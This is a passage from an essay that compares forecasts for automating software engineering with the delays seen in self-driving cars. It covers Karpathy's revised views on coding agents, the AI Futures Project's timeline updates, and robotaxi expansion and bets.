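People also choose driving as the example because automating it took longer than expected. Image recognition improved suddenly after 2012, so people don't usually cite it as a warning about delays. A fair estimate of how likely delays are would need to cover many technologies that once looked nearly finished, including those that were finished soon afterward.

### Karpathy before and after December 2025

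Andrej Karpathy, who supplied the comparison behind Peterman's essay, has since changed his own forecasts. In the October 2025 interview with Patel, he rejected the industry's talk of a "year of agents" and predicted a "decade of agents." He had in mind an agent that a company could employ like an intern, which would need to use a computer well, handle images as well as text, and remember what it was taught. He guessed that solving these problems would take about ten years.

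He was also unimpressed with coding agents at the time. He had just written nanochat, a small open-source project for building a chatbot from scratch, and found agents little help because the code was too unusual. He relied mainly on code completion.

Two months later Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C* quotes part of the post, in which he compares the new tools to a powerful alien technology and their effect on the profession to a magnitude 9 earthquake. In January 2026 he reported that agents had gone from doing about 20% of his coding in November to about 80% in December, and that they had crossed a threshold of coherence that month. In February he added that coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically had worked since. According to Twyman, the podcaster Rob Wiblin had also become pessimistic about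 AI progress, but later reversed his view and credited Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for the change.

Karpathy had withdrawn his judgment that coding agents were of little use for serious programming. In these posts, he did not take back the march of nines or his ten-year forecast, which concerned agents that could do an employee's job. He warned that agents still made subtle conceptual mistakes and acted on wrong assumptions without checking them. He wrote that they needed a person to supply direction and judgment, and worked best on well-specified tasks with testable results. When he said in March that he had written no code for months, he meant that he had not typed it himself. AI was writing most of his code under his supervision.

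His experience is evidence against using driving to predict how quickly agents can go from a nuisance to a useful tool, but it doesn't show how long people will have to supervise them.

His two dates allow a rough calculation of that delay. His near-perfect Waymo ride was around 2014, and driving has still not reached full range about 12 years later. Suppose coding agents in December 2025 had as many doublings left to go as self-driving had in 2014, and get through them four to six times as fast:

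12 ÷ 6 = 2 years

12 ÷ 4 = 3 years

On those assumptions, software would reach full range at the end of 2027 or 2028 at the earliest, because driving's delay isn't over. The calculation also applies a pace measured on Teslas to a delay that began with a ride in a Waymo, and it measures software's progress at 50% success. If the slower growth at 80% success in OpenAI's data is a better guide, software is progressing barely faster than driving and would need at least 11 years. Someone could accept the whole analogy and still expect either a short delay or a long one.

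### Current forecasts for software

The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, has published some of the most detailed forecasts for software and has revised them in both directions. The group's *Our first project* summarizes its April 2025 scenario, in which AI completely automates coding in early 2027. In December 2025 the group moved that date about three years later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario.

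A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

This forecast could come true without companies replacing their engineers. Suppose a company's engineers and agents together produce $10 million of work a month, while the agents alone would produce $4 million and the engineers alone $3 million. The company would rather lose its engineers than its agents, so the agents count as an Automated Coder. But the engineers add $6 million a month to what the agents would produce alone, so the company should keep them if they cost less than that.

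In November 2026 the forecasts moved much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. The forecasters also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would include the full range of software tasks.

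They reached these dates in several ways. Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing which experiments to run gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation gives late 2027, and staff estimates of their own productivity give mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress, gives a median of February 2027.

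The agreement between these methods is less reassuring because they depend heavily on evidence about one company. METR's uncertain estimates influenced the forecasts more than any other single factor. The forecasters' model also failed its latest test. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The forecasters were right to revise the model, but there is little reason to trust the new version's dates to within a few months.

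Others have also shortened their forecasts. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said most of a decade. Zvi is less confident about 2027, but would be surprised if no AI came close to fully automating AI research by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development.

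Lee offered a more modest extrapolation in April. If time horizons keep doubling every six or seven months, language models should complete tasks in 2027 that take people a week, and tasks in 2028 that take people a month. Naam thinks such extrapolations are already failing on real work.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organizations than on capabilities. They could be right even if an AI that outperforms every human researcher arrives in 2027.

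### Current forecasts for driving

Most current driving forecasts concern where passengers will be able to ride. In August 2026, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that driverless cars were available through its app in 7 cities and would be in as many as 15 by the end of the year (Yildirim, 2026, *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’*). Uber expects to spend more than $10 billion on this over the coming years. Khosrowshahi wants robotaxis to spread more slowly and deliberately than AI has, to avoid a backlash.

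Two well-known programmers, John Carmack and Jeff Atwood, have a $10,000 charity bet on whether fully self-driving (Level 5) cars will be commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030 (codinghorror, *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*). Carmack bet that they will. Waymo's Level 4 service wouldn't count, however many cities it reached, because the terms excuse a car from driving only in natural disasters and emergencies. Atwood looks likely to win, since robotaxi companies can earn money by adding one city at a time and have little reason to make their cars work on every remote road by 2030.

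Brooks has long argued that driverless cars will take longer than most people think. In 2018 he made a list of dated predictions, many in the form "no earlier than". One, included in the review by Brooks (2021), was that a freeway lane would be reserved for driverless cars no earlier than 2021. Only faster progress than he expected can prove a prediction like this wrong. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo has beaten that date by years, unless its use of remote assistance disqualifies it.

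| Forecast | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | Ability |
| Lee: month-long software tasks in 2028, if the trend continues | Ability on well-defined tasks |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: AI won't replace software engineers | Replacement |
| Uber: driverless cars in up to 15 cities by the end of 2026 | Availability |
| Carmack: Level 5 cars in major cities by 2030 | Ability and availability |

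None of these forecasters gives a date by which most drivers or software engineers will have lost their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to forecasting employment, but their "won't" has no deadline, so continued growth in engineering jobs can support their claim but never prove it. The AI Futures Project's forecast is easier to disprove, because it will be wrong if AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027 and nobody has deliberately slowed development.
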